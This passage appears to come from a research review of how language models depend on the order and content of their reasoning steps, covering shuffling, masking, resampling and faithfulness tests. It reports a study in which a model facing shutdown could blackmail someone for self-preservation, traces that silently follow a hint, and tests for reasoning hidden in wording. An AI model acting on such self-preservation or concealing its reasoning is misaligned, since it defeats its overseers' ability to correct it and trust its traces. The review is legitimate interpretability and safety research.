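Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that shuffling lines causes a loss of less than 0.5 percentage points, but this is true for five of the nine rows of results. On the coding benchmark CodeElo, OLMo lost 9.6 points and GPT-OSS lost 6.9. Each CodeElo score is based on 408 answers, so OLMo's loss is nearly three standard errors and GPT-OSS's is about two, even without the extra precision of a paired analysis.

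Code is probably more sensitive to reordering because the chain often contains a draft of the program, and the lines of a program only work in certain orders. The answer is also a whole program rather than a number that the model can pick out. Scrambling the words within each line lowered OLMo's score far more, to 3.9%, about half of what it scored with no chain.

With only 30 problems behind the AIME figures, OLMo's identical scores of 78.0% are compatible with a true loss of several points.

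OLMo and DeepSeek also did about as well on AIME with all the words in random order. This result is harder to interpret because the random-word control described earlier brought accuracy close to zero, even though it should keep nearly the same words in nearly the same proportions as a shuffle does. Perhaps the replacement words actually came from a wider pool. Until someone explains the difference in accuracy, the word-level results are weaker evidence than the line-level ones.

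The tolerance for shuffled lines seems to come from pretraining, at least in mathematics. OLMo's base version, which had no training beyond pretraining, scored 78.3% on AIME with the lines in order and 78.7% with them shuffled. But on code, the base version lost 15.3 points, more than the finished model did.

Wang and Wei found a similar tolerance in newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, using far more questions. One model wrote a chain, and the same model or a different one read it and answered. They tested eight such pairings. One of them gave these results on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

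| What the reading model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chain | 49.9% |
| The chain with all its words shuffled | 69.6% |
| The chain cut into three-word blocks and shuffled | 78.3% |
| The chain with its sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| The full chain in order | 84.2% |

To measure how much word order the model needs, Wang and Wei define a gap-recovery score,

GR(n) = (A(n) − A(words)) / (A(sentences) − A(words)),

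where A is accuracy and n is the number of words in each block. Here GR(3) = (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6) ≈ 0.63. Keeping the words in threes therefore restores nearly two-thirds of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences.

Shuffling sentences lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at most 2.7 points across all eight pairings. On MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems without answer options, four of the eight pairings scored slightly higher after the shuffle. But mathematics needed longer blocks, and four pairings reached half recovery only with five-word blocks. This fits the length of a simple equation, since "12 × 3 = 36" counts as five words when a program splits text at spaces, and three-word blocks always break it up.

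Their controls rule out several simple explanations. Deleting the sentences that stated an answer made no detectable difference on MMLU-Pro or on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and lowered the score on a logic test by about half a point. Accuracy fell steadily as they cut longer pieces from the end of the chain, so the useful content wasn't concentrated in a closing summary. When they replaced words copied from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only about 6–8% of the time. The controls with Wikipedia passages and shuffled questions, described earlier, also distinguished chains from other text.

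Wang and Wei conclude that a finished chain helps mainly through which words it contains and which words are next to each other. This is a reasonable explanation for multiple-choice questions, where many sentences in a chain can each favour the same option. It's less convincing for derivations, because a shuffled sentence can still contain a complete inference. For example, "36 + 40 = 76" includes both inputs wherever it appears in the chain.

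*Reasoning or Fluency?* used a model's confidence in whole reasoning traces to choose among several answers to a question, and shuffling the sentences in the traces also left the accuracy of the chosen answers largely stable.

### Hiding the words, the answer or the question

Order became much more important in some of the tests that Chen and colleagues ran with parts of the text missing. They masked every letter in the chain, masked the correct answer, removed the question, or combined these changes. The results for GPT-OSS on AIME were:

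| Hidden from the model | Lines in order | Lines shuffled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 90.9% | −0.4 |
| Answer | 73.3% | 71.3% | −2.0 |
| Question | 89.3% | 91.3% | +2.0 |
| Question and answer | 63.7% | 65.7% | +2.0 |
| Words | 96.0% | 90.6% | −5.4 |
| Words and answer | 68.1% | 51.8% | −16.3 |
| Words and question | 92.8% | 54.0% | −38.8 |
| Words, question and answer | 18.8% | 3.6% | −15.2 |

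Shuffling changed accuracy by at most 2 points when the words were visible, and lowered it by 5 to 39 points when they weren't. The words and the order therefore seem to provide some of the same information. A phrase such as "so the total is" identifies a line's role wherever the line appears, and without such phrases, position is one of the few remaining clues to that role.

Hiding the words raised accuracy from 91.3% to 96.0%, and then shuffling the lines lowered it by 5.4 points to 90.6%. Chen and colleagues describe the loss from the two changes together as minimal, because 90.6% is close to the 91.3% for an unaltered chain.

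The 39-point loss is probably about finding the answer rather than deriving it. If a model sees only equations, with no question and no words, it can often succeed by taking the last result, and a shuffle removes that clue. The pen chain would become five equations in random order, with 76 and 68.40 both looking like possible totals. (A careful reader could still notice that 68.40 is the only result that no other line uses.)

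The fall from 68.1% to 51.8% is better evidence that order helps with the derivation, because the answer is hidden in both conditions and the model has to rebuild it from the remaining equations. Deleting the letters and the answer instead of masking them gave a similar fall, from 58.7% to 46.7%. These tests used only one model and the same 30 problems, so the 16-point loss could be less than two standard errors, although the 39-point loss is too large for that to matter.

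Order may also help a model ignore misleading text. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% when the lines were in order, but fell from 90.9% to 86.3% when they were shuffled.

### Premises in the question

A model reads the premises in a question before it writes any reasoning steps, so the order of the premises can influence how it builds the chain. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) studied this with the leading models of the time in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They gave each model some facts and some rules of the form "If A then B", asked it to prove a conclusion, and counted a proof as correct only if every step was valid.

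With 12 rules, all needed for the proof, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 96.5% of the time when the rules came in the order the proof used them. In four other orders, it succeeded between 76.0% and 84.5% of the time. The success rate of Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 88.0% in proof order to 57.5% in reverse order.

The models tended to use the rules in the order listed. When the next rule didn't apply yet, they often invented the fact it required. PaLM 2-L made this error in 8.5% of problems when the rules were listed in proof order and 30.0% when they were listed in reverse order.

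Chen, Chi and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems, which lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0%. In one reordered problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, uses half the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The sentence about him losing 10 bills on the way home comes after all of these steps. All four models solved the original version but failed on the reordered one. The reasoning chain shown in the paper subtracts the 10 lost bills at the end and reaches 290 instead of 240.

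These figures probably overstate the typical effect of reordering a problem. To help rewrite the problems, the researchers used a program that tried different orders until one made a model fail. They could then use that order if it didn't change the correct answer.

Newer models seem to depend much less on premise order. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes problems about spatial relations such as in front of and behind, found that reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Wording mattered far more than order for these models, as fully rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

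The 1.4-point figure could still hide many changed answers. When the same researchers added irrelevant premises, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right.

Order may also affect a model's internal states when it makes no difference to the answer. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, whose main finding came up earlier, used problems that list rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, along with irrelevant ones, and ask for G(F(3)). Each of 16 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, received 100 problems in the same 50 orders. The study then measured how distinctly each model's internal states reflected the order:

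signal-to-noise ratio = variation between the averages for different orders / variation between problems in the same order.

If order had no effect on the internal states, the ratio would be near zero. The rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy was 0.86 for two-step problems with four irrelevant chains of rules, 0.73 for two-step problems with seven, and 0.62 for three-step problems with four. The three-step correlation was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for model size.

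This is a correlation across models, so keeping track of order may not be what makes a model accurate. The ratio may also reflect position rather than which rule depends on which. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' conjecture that models treat chains roughly as unordered sets of constraints. If an answer stays the same after the steps are shuffled, the model may be largely ignoring their order, or it may be registering the order and compensating for it.

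### Worked examples in the prompt

Early chain-of-thought prompts contained a few solved problems for the model to imitate. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022), the researchers altered the solutions in these examples and measured how well InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, then solved new school mathematics problems:

| Solutions in the prompt | Accuracy on new problems |
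|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning, with steps that still follow on from one another | 39.5% |
| Numbers shuffled | 35.8% |
| Wording shuffled | 25.8% |
| Numbers and wording both shuffled | 23.1% |
| No solutions, only answers | 15.4% |

Disordered examples did more harm than invalid ones. When the researchers shuffled the wording in the examples, 14 of the 20 new model solutions they inspected were incoherent in the same way.

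However, Wang and colleagues shuffled the numbers and the wording separately, which produced statements like "After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 pieces left." Shuffling whole sentences would have left each statement true. Some of the damage may therefore have come from nonsense within the sentences rather than from the order of the steps.

The effect also depended on what the model had already learned. None of these changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, a Google model already trained on chains of thought for the same kinds of task. Current reasoning models don't need worked examples, so this experiment is mainly useful as a small-scale version of what happens in training.

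### Traces used for training

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, altered the traces that a model learned from. They started with 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered version, and tested the copies on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
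| No training on traces | 54.2% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

(The published table gives the average without training as 56.7%, but the four scores behind it average 54.2%.)

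Shuffling all the steps removed most of the benefit of training, while training on wrong answers removed about a quarter of it. Deleting or replacing all the steps left the model worse than before training. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that a model learns the structure of long reasoning more than its content. This fits most of the table, but the 2.7% score after training on random digits shows that the content can't be arbitrary.

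The model trained on shuffled steps still wrote long answers full of words like "wait". More than 92% of these answers opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively", though no earlier approach had been given, and the model referred back to cases it had never introduced. It had evidently learned what individual steps look like but not which steps can come first.

By contrast, He and colleagues improved models' reasoning by training them on logically equivalent reorderings. The models and tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that the harm comes from putting steps before their premises, not from departing from one standard order.

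Arithmetic shows more clearly why order matters in learning. Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, trained small GPT-2 models to print sequences in which each number depends on the one before. In one task, the model adds each input to the previous output and writes 0 if the sum is negative, so the inputs 3, −5 and 4 give the outputs 3, 0 and 4. Each output takes one addition in that order, but in reverse order the model must do the whole calculation before it can print the first number, 4.

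On six tasks of this kind with 20 outputs, models trained on the forward order got between 99.6% and 100% of sequences entirely right, while models trained on the reverse order got between 0.1% and 9.4%. For multiplication, the reverse order works better because carries move from right to left. With products of up to 20 digits, models that wrote the last digit first got 98.2% right, compared with 9.7% for models that wrote the first digit first.

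A model may fail to learn a task even when the reasoning steps are in a valid order. Sato and colleagues also tested systems of several linked variables, using four valid orders and a full reversal for each system. In one system, the valid orders gave success rates from 63.0% to 100%, and the reversal gave 0%. In another, two valid orders gave 100%, while the other two and the reversal gave 0%.

These tasks are an extreme case, because a model learning from bare sequences of numbers lacks many of the clues found in ordinary worked solutions. Sato and colleagues exclude natural language from their scope because words such as "it" hint at the original order even after sentences move, and because language models stay moderately accurate when the order is poor.

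### Why writing needs order more than reading does

One way to compare these experiments is to ask how much of the benefit of a chain, an example or a training trace disappears when its parts are out of order:

| What was shuffled | Benefit in the usual order | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of a finished chain, AIME, GPT-OSS | 87.3 points | 0.4% |
| Sentences of a finished chain, MMLU-Pro | 34.3 points | 2% |
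| Lines of a finished chain, CodeElo, OLMo | 48.3 points | 20% |
| Worked examples, school mathematics | 33.1 points | 77% |
| Training traces, four mathematics benchmarks | 12.1 points | 84% |

The models, tasks and kinds of shuffle all differ, so only the large gap between the first three rows and the last two deserves much weight. The gap fits the earlier distinction between writing a chain and extracting an answer from it. Unlike a model reading a finished chain, a model that writes a step before its premises has to do several calculations at once without writing them down, as in the reversed arithmetic tasks.

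The evidence that a fully trained model needs to write its reasoning steps in order is still indirect. Training and prompting experiments show that disordered steps affect what a model learns or imitates. A more direct test would make a trained model write the same steps in valid and invalid orders and compare how often each step is correct.

A model's tolerance for reordered steps need not be permanent. Yu and colleagues train models with a reward that rises when reordering the steps makes the answer less likely.

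### Unordered evidence, redundancy or repair

A model can get the right answer from a shuffled chain for several possible reasons, which have different implications for whether its steps depend on one another.

The lines may work as unordered evidence, like the remarks about the film. A chain for a multiple-choice question could contain many lines that each favour one option. The steady decline that Wang and Wei saw when they cut chains from the end fits this explanation.

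Another possibility is that the chain is redundant. It may state the same result several times, and each step usually repeats the numbers it needs. In the pen chain, a reader can follow "76 − 7.60 = 68.40" before seeing the lines that produced 76 and 7.60. The model could therefore reach the same answer from shuffled steps even if every step had depended on earlier ones when the model wrote the chain.

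The model might also work out which step came from which by using words such as "therefore" or matching numbers between lines. In that case, the dependencies also matter when the model reads the chain, and shuffling the steps doesn't hide them.

Two changes to the chain before shuffling would help to tell these explanations apart. An experimenter could remove repeated results but keep the words, or hide the words but keep the repeated results. If only one explanation applied, the predictions would be:

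| Change made before shuffling | Unordered evidence | Redundancy | Repair using words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove repeated results | Order still doesn't matter | Order starts to matter | Order still doesn't matter |
| Hide the words | Order still doesn't matter | Order still doesn't matter | Order starts to matter |

The tests with hidden words favour repair as the explanation for GPT-OSS's tolerance of shuffling, since order began to matter once the words were hidden. Redundancy in the final answer can't be the main reason, because masking the answer while leaving the words visible made shuffling only slightly more harmful. These studies didn't remove repeated intermediate results, so that form of redundancy remains a possible explanation.

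A simpler explanation for small models is that they copy the answer from the end of the solution. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) gave models with 1 to 3 billion parameters worked solutions to school mathematics problems and forced them to answer. Shuffling the steps removed about 32% of the accuracy gained from the solutions for a Qwen model and 17% for a Llama model. Shuffling the other steps but keeping the one with the answer last restored 99% of the lost accuracy for Qwen and 93% for Llama, so nearly all of the loss came from moving the answer. When a sentence at the end gave a wrong number as the answer, the models copied it 87–95% of the time.

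Copying doesn't explain the results for larger models. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters copied the wrong number only 9.5% of the time, and GPT-OSS kept its accuracy when false answers outnumbered true ones. But for small models, the position of the answer can explain almost all of the effect of shuffling, so keeping the last step in place is an essential control.

Liu also tested logic puzzles with lettered options, where there is no final number to copy. Shuffling lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy from 89.5% to 39.5% and the small Llama model's from 43.1% to 9.2%, although guessing would give 33.3%. These puzzles differ from arithmetic in several ways, so the missing number may not be the only cause. Still, the results show that a model's answer can depend heavily on the order of steps in a finished chain, and that findings from mathematics may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

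None of these studies of finished chains compared valid with invalid reorderings. If a model treats the lines as unordered evidence, both kinds should do equally little harm. If it repairs the chain, invalid orders should be harder to repair, especially when the answer is masked and few words are left to help.

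## Measuring whether an earlier step changes a later one

Most of the reordering tests measure only the final answer, which doesn't show whether one step constrains another. If someone deletes Step 1 of the finished pen chain and the model still answers 68.40, Step 3 may not depend on Step 1, or it may depend on Step 1's result as preserved in the 76. With the film review, the answer can change even though no observation affects any other.

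Forcing an early answer can also miss a step's effect when that effect depends on work the model hasn't done yet. *Thought Anchors* gives the example of a question about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons toward 20, because each of the five digits takes four bits, but the right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. In its 13th sentence the model starts converting the number to decimal, which makes it far more likely to eventually answer 19. An answer forced at that point doesn't reflect the change, because the model hasn't finished the conversion.

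### Hiding one step and scoring another

A direct measure compares the log-probability of a later step with the earlier step present and with it hidden:

D(i → j) = log P(sⱼ | q, all earlier steps) − log P(sⱼ | q, all earlier steps except sᵢ).

The model that wrote the trace has to supply both probabilities. D is positive if step i makes step j more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. These are illustrative numbers for the pen chain, with natural logarithms:

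| Hidden step | Scored step | Probability with it visible | Probability with it hidden | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Step 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Step 3 | Step 4 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Step 1 | Step 4 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

This pattern matches the dependency graph, which has no arrow from Step 1 to Step 4.

Nearly all of the 0.41 in the first row would come from the token "36". Once the model has that token, it can finish "36 + 40 = 76" without Step 1. Averaging over the line's five symbols would lower the score to 0.08, so an average can make a real dependence in a long sentence look negligible.

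The score can also be too low because the model can recompute the hidden step. The question gives 12 pens at $3, so with Step 1 hidden the model might still give Step 3 a probability of 0.88, and D would be 0.02. This shows the model can do without Step 1, but it may still copy the 36 when Step 1 is visible. One remedy is to change the step instead of hiding it, as in the earlier example with 12 × 3 = 35. Another is to use quantities that are hard to multiply without writing anything down, such as 4,817 × 263.

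Repeated wording can cause the opposite error. Suppose the model made a false start with "10% of 20 pens is 2 pens" and later wrote "10% of 76 is 7.60". Hiding the false start might halve the probability of the later line just because the phrase "10% of" is no longer in the context. D would be 0.69, the same as for Step 3, although the later line uses nothing from the false start. To check, an experimenter could replace the false start with "10% of 50 cups is 5 cups". If the later line becomes likely again, the missing wording caused the drop.

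*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a related with-and-without test. A verifier model estimates the probability that a step follows from the passages it cites, first with those passages visible and then with them blacked out. Repeated wording affects this test less, because the verifier judges whether the step follows, not how likely the model was to write it. But the test measures whether the verifier needs the cited passages, which is closer to textual dependence. For example, a verifier can confirm that 12 × 3 = 36 without seeing them.

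### Resampling the continuation

*Thought Anchors* has the model write a new continuation instead of scoring a fixed one. The paper tests a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It uses one correct and one incorrect trace per problem, averaging 144 sentences each.

For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. The replacement often meant the same as the original, so they counted only the cases where it was clearly different. They defined the sentence's importance as

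importance(sᵢ) = KL[P(answer | sᵢ replaced) ‖ P(answer | sᵢ kept)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model is right 90% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, and all wrong answers count as one, the importance is 0.51.

Plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, were more important on this measure than calculations and recalled facts, although they were less common. Plans made up 15.5% of sentences and expressions of uncertainty 14.0%, compared with 32.7% for calculations and 20.1% for recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations ranked highest. Plans probably rank above calculations on the first measure because a plan largely determines which calculations follow. Once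 the plan is to convert to decimal, almost every continuation does the conversion, so no single line of arithmetic changes the final answer.

This differs from a map of premises, where "Let me try another method" supports no later step. However, the model could easily have either solved or failed the problems tested. On a problem it always solves, a plan would have little to change.

The same continuations provide a measure of step-to-step dependence:

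importance(sᵢ → sⱼ) = P(sⱼ appears | sᵢ kept) − P(sⱼ appears | sᵢ replaced).

One trace is about a book whose pages are numbered 1 to 488, and the question is how many more 4s than 8s the printer needs. These are some of the scores:

| Earlier sentence | Later sentence | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to count the 4s in the units place | Starts with the 4s | +0.39 |
| Remarks that the difference seems large | Goes through each step again | +0.32 |
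| Adds up the 4s and gets 187 | Rechecks the 4s in the hundreds place | −0.22 |
| Rechecks the 4s in the hundreds place | States the final answer | +0.41 |

The negative score makes sense because a clear total leaves less reason to check. The model's mistake was in the units place, where it counted 48 fours instead of 49, so the recheck didn't help.

With 100 continuations in each condition, the standard error of these differences can reach 0.07, or more when few replacements differ in meaning. Scores of 0.3 or 0.4 are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. *Thought Anchors* also calls the influence of four early sentences on a later check "sizeable", but their scores are between 0.06 and 0.12, so any one of them could be due to chance.

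The method also has trouble detecting changed numbers. It counts a later sentence as appearing if some sentence in the new continuation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. A final sentence that gives 90 instead of 89 would probably still count as a match. Resampling is therefore better at showing that one step prompts another than at showing that a later step uses an earlier result.

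### Blocking attention to a step

Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence. To isolate the direct effect, *Thought Anchors* keeps the text fixed and prevents every later token from attending to the chosen sentence in any layer. It then measures how much the model's predictions change at each token of a later sentence. This measure is close to D, but it uses the KL divergence over all possible next tokens. The divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether the hidden sentence made the later one more or less likely.

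Blocking attention takes much less computation than resampling. A trace of 144 sentences needs about 144 extra passes through the model, whereas resampling every sentence takes over 14,000 new continuations. But in normal use, a model never processes a context with a sentence blocked out, so its predictions may change for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

The researchers therefore checked the attention scores against the resampling scores. The two were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. *Thought Anchors* treats this as substantial, given that one method measures direct effects and the other total effects, and that resampling is noisy. The correlation is still weak support for treating an individual score as a link between two sentences. Both scores probably also tend to be higher for neighbouring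 sentences, which alone could produce some of the correlation.

A third method measures where attention goes without blocking it. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Disabling 512 of these heads, out of 1,920 in the model, reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while disabling other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. These heads evidently affect accuracy, but a sentence's attention score also depends on its position in the trace.

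Dalton blocked attention during column addition, where the dependences are known because each column may pass a carry to the next. Dalton had a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model add long numbers step by step, hid the step that applies a carry, and let the model continue with that step still hidden. This changed the affected digit of the answer hardly more often than hiding a random passage did. But the previous step usually includes the carry as well. Hiding both steps disrupted the fully trained model significantly more than hiding a random pair.

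A step can therefore look unnecessary only because its neighbour contains the same information. The test is imperfect because hiding both steps also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing. Even so, a test that hides one step at a time will tend to miss dependences when a trace repeats information.

### When the model writes the deleted step again

Resampling has a similar problem. If an experimenter removes Step 1 of the pen chain, the model may write "12 × 3 = 36" one line later and continue as before. In *Thought Branches*, a follow-up to *Thought Anchors*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how persistent a sentence is. They resample from the sentence, find the closest match in the new continuation, and resample again from there. The number of rounds until nothing similar appears is the sentence's resilience. They also recalculate a sentence's importance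 using only continuations in which its content never returns.

The main test was a scenario in which a model reads that a company will shut it down and discovers a secret it could use for blackmail. In four reasoning models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects. Under the original measure, all types of sentence had similar importance.

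The importance of plans may be exaggerated, because keeping only continuations that never return to a plan for blackmail selects those that are unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. This bias would tend to increase the measured effect of a sentence, so it doesn't explain why self-preservation sentences had almost no importance.

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of changing a chain by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern and similar ideas. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other traces, or sampled from the model at the point of insertion. In the blackmail scenario, only the sampled sentences had large and consistent effects on the decision. The others seemed out of place, and the model often continued as if they were absent. But the sampled sentences were more specific to the context, so their content, not just their fit,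 may have mattered.

The result was different in mathematics, where the model continued as if the inserted text were absent after 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of sampled ones. Handwritten changes to a calculation, such as turning 36 into 35, may therefore still be a fair test.

Small scores for individual steps can also hide a large combined influence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and kept 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer pieces of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The model became more likely to choose the hinted answer as the pieces grew, usually gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. Testing one sentence at a time could therefore show almost no influence in such a trace.

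### Do causal scores match the links a reader would draw?

If later steps are computed from the steps they appear to use, hiding a premise should affect its conclusion more than hiding an unrelated step. *ReasoningFlow* tested this by calculating attention-blocking scores for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on AIME and GPQA, and using high scores to predict the arrows in its discourse graphs. For QwQ-32B on AIME, the scores predicted the arrows better than chance. But in all four combinations of model and benchmark, they were not clearly better than a rule that links each step to the few steps just before it.

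Linking each step to the two before it is a stronger baseline than it sounds. On the pen chain, this rule gives seven arrows, including all five correct ones. Reasoning steps tend to use recent results, so a method can do well without any information about the steps' content.

*ReasoningFlow* concludes that causal dependences between steps do not reflect the discourse structure. At least three explanations are possible, and they have different implications.

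The text and the computation differ. A model may work out a result again from the question while the text presents it as following from an earlier line, or a passing remark may influence a later step without being a premise. As evidence, the researchers inspected 30 of the highest-scoring links that were missing from the graphs and found that in 23 of them, the steps had no connection or only a distant one. But a distant connection isn't necessarily a contradiction, because an early step can affect a later one through several others.

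The causal measure is flawed. Dalton's experiment shows that hiding one step can fail to reveal a dependence when nearby text repeats the information. Repeated wording can also make the measure indicate a dependence that doesn't exist. Earlier sentences have an advantage in scoring because more text follows them, so *OBC-Prune* (2026), which uses similar scores to decide which parts of a model to remove, subtracts a correction.

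There is also evidence that models represent more of the structure than these scores show. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict from a model's internal states which statements in a proof are directly connected. The probes did much better when the model had read the full problem than when it had seen only the individual statements. Adjusting the internal states towards the correct structure also corrected some wrong answers.

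But a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. Dalton could read carries from Olmo's internal states, yet attempts to change a carry there rarely changed the sum as predicted. Zhong and colleagues worked mainly with problems that have a known proof, so their probes may recover the structure of the problem rather than the structure of the trace the model writes.

The remaining 7 of the 30 inspected links were annotation errors, though the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. Software drew the arrows in the graphs, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators. The software was also told that a step's sources are usually close by, which may have biased the graphs towards the nearest-steps rule. Nobody checked the other kind of mismatch, where the graph has an arrow but the causal score is low.

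The flawed measure is probably the main cause of the mismatches, since it fails even where the dependences are known. Annotation errors account for a minority of the strongest mismatches. The text and the computation probably do differ as well, but this comparison can't show by how much. A better test would check whether, among pairs of steps the same distance apart, those joined by an arrow have higher scores. Using traces whose dependences are fixed in advance would also remove the annotation errors.

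### Confidence scores and a contrastive metric

*Reasoning or Fluency?* tests whether confidence scores, which use a model's token probabilities to choose among several solutions, depend on the links between steps. Three small models wrote ten solutions to each question in five benchmarks. The researchers then scored each step with the other steps hidden:

R̃ = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens in the same step),

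where n is the number of tokens in the solution. In a stricter version, they hid the question as well. The accuracies of the chosen solutions, averaged over the benchmarks, were:

| What the score was based on | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution in order | 51.77% | 32.02% | 32.35% |
| Steps hidden from one another | 49.98% | 29.70% | 32.11% |
| Question hidden too | 49.37% | 28.36% | 32.06% |
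| Steps shuffled | 50.06% | 30.13% | 34.58% |

The paper's tables are inconsistent. The averages include an accuracy of 36.39% for Qwen on school mathematics, but the detailed results give about 96%. The detailed results still support a similar conclusion about shuffling, with average losses of 0.3 points for Qwen, 2.1 for Llama and 1.3 for Phi.

This doesn't show that the steps are independent. Hiding earlier steps could make every line much less likely, but if the scores of all ten solutions fall by similar amounts, the same solution still ranks first. Which solution ranks first also doesn't affect accuracy when all ten are right, as must often happen when a model scores 96%.

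The researchers propose a contrastive metric that subtracts part of the confidence that remains when the context is hidden:

R_causal = R − α × R̂.

The contrastive score is R − αR̂, where R is the ordinary score, R̂ is the score with the other steps and the question hidden, and α is 0.5. Suppose Step 3 of the pen chain has a mean log-probability of −0.1 in context and −2.3 by itself. Its contrastive score is −0.1 − 0.5 × (−2.3) = 1.05. A stock phrase such as "Let's work through this" might score −0.2 either way, which gives a contrastive score of −0.1. The metric therefore gives higher scores to lines that are likely because of what came before them.

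R̂ applies the idea behind D to all the earlier steps at once. But computing R̂ also involves hiding the question, so a line can score well if it depends on the question but not on any earlier step.

The text of the paper reports that the metric improves accuracy by 0.39 points, from 38.72% to 39.11%. Its table of results for self-certainty, one of the confidence scores, shows a small loss instead. These are the averages over the three models and five benchmarks:

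| Solutions scored | Self-certainty | Contrastive metric |
|---|---|---|
| In order | 58.57% | 57.92% |
| Shuffled | 57.25% | 56.93% |

The contrastive metric did slightly worse on all five benchmarks when the steps were in order. It also lost less accuracy from shuffling (1.0 points against 1.3), although it was meant to be more sensitive to the links between steps. A version that hides the earlier steps but keeps the question would test more directly whether those links matter.

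## Removing, truncating and corrupting steps: the other faithfulness tests

Most faithfulness tests change the content of a reasoning chain but keep its steps in the same order. Researchers cut the chain short, delete a step or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. This measures how much the answer depends on the steps. Each test can catch only some kinds of unfaithful chain.

### The four tests of 2023

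Lanham and colleagues began with three ways a chain could mislead its reader. The model might have settled on its answer before writing the chain. It might use the extra tokens for calculations that the chain doesn't mention. Or it might encode information in its choice of words that a human reader wouldn't notice. They designed four tests:

- Early answering: cut the chain off after each sentence and ask for the answer. If the answer is already the final one, the remaining sentences made no difference to it.
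- Adding mistakes: put a mistake into one sentence, then let the model write the rest of the chain and answer. If the answer survives, the model may have settled on it in advance.
- Filler tokens: replace the chain with rows of dots. If accuracy rises above the level without a chain, the model is doing useful work that the text doesn't show.
- Paraphrasing: have a model reword the chain without seeing the question. If accuracy falls, the original wording carried something beyond its meaning.

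They tried these on a 175-billion-parameter assistant, using eight multiple-choice benchmarks and chains that averaged four sentences. For the first two tests, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the point where they changed the chain, and calculated the area over the curve. An area of 0 means that the answer never changed. These are five of the eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy gained from the chain |
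|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The chain of thought changed the answer to over 60% of AQuA questions but under 10% of ARC Easy questions. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

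Dots never improved accuracy, and paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals. So for this model, neither extra tokens alone nor hidden meanings in the wording explained the benefit of a chain. The dots are weaker evidence than the paraphrases, because a model might be able to do unstated reasoning alongside meaningful words but not alongside dots.

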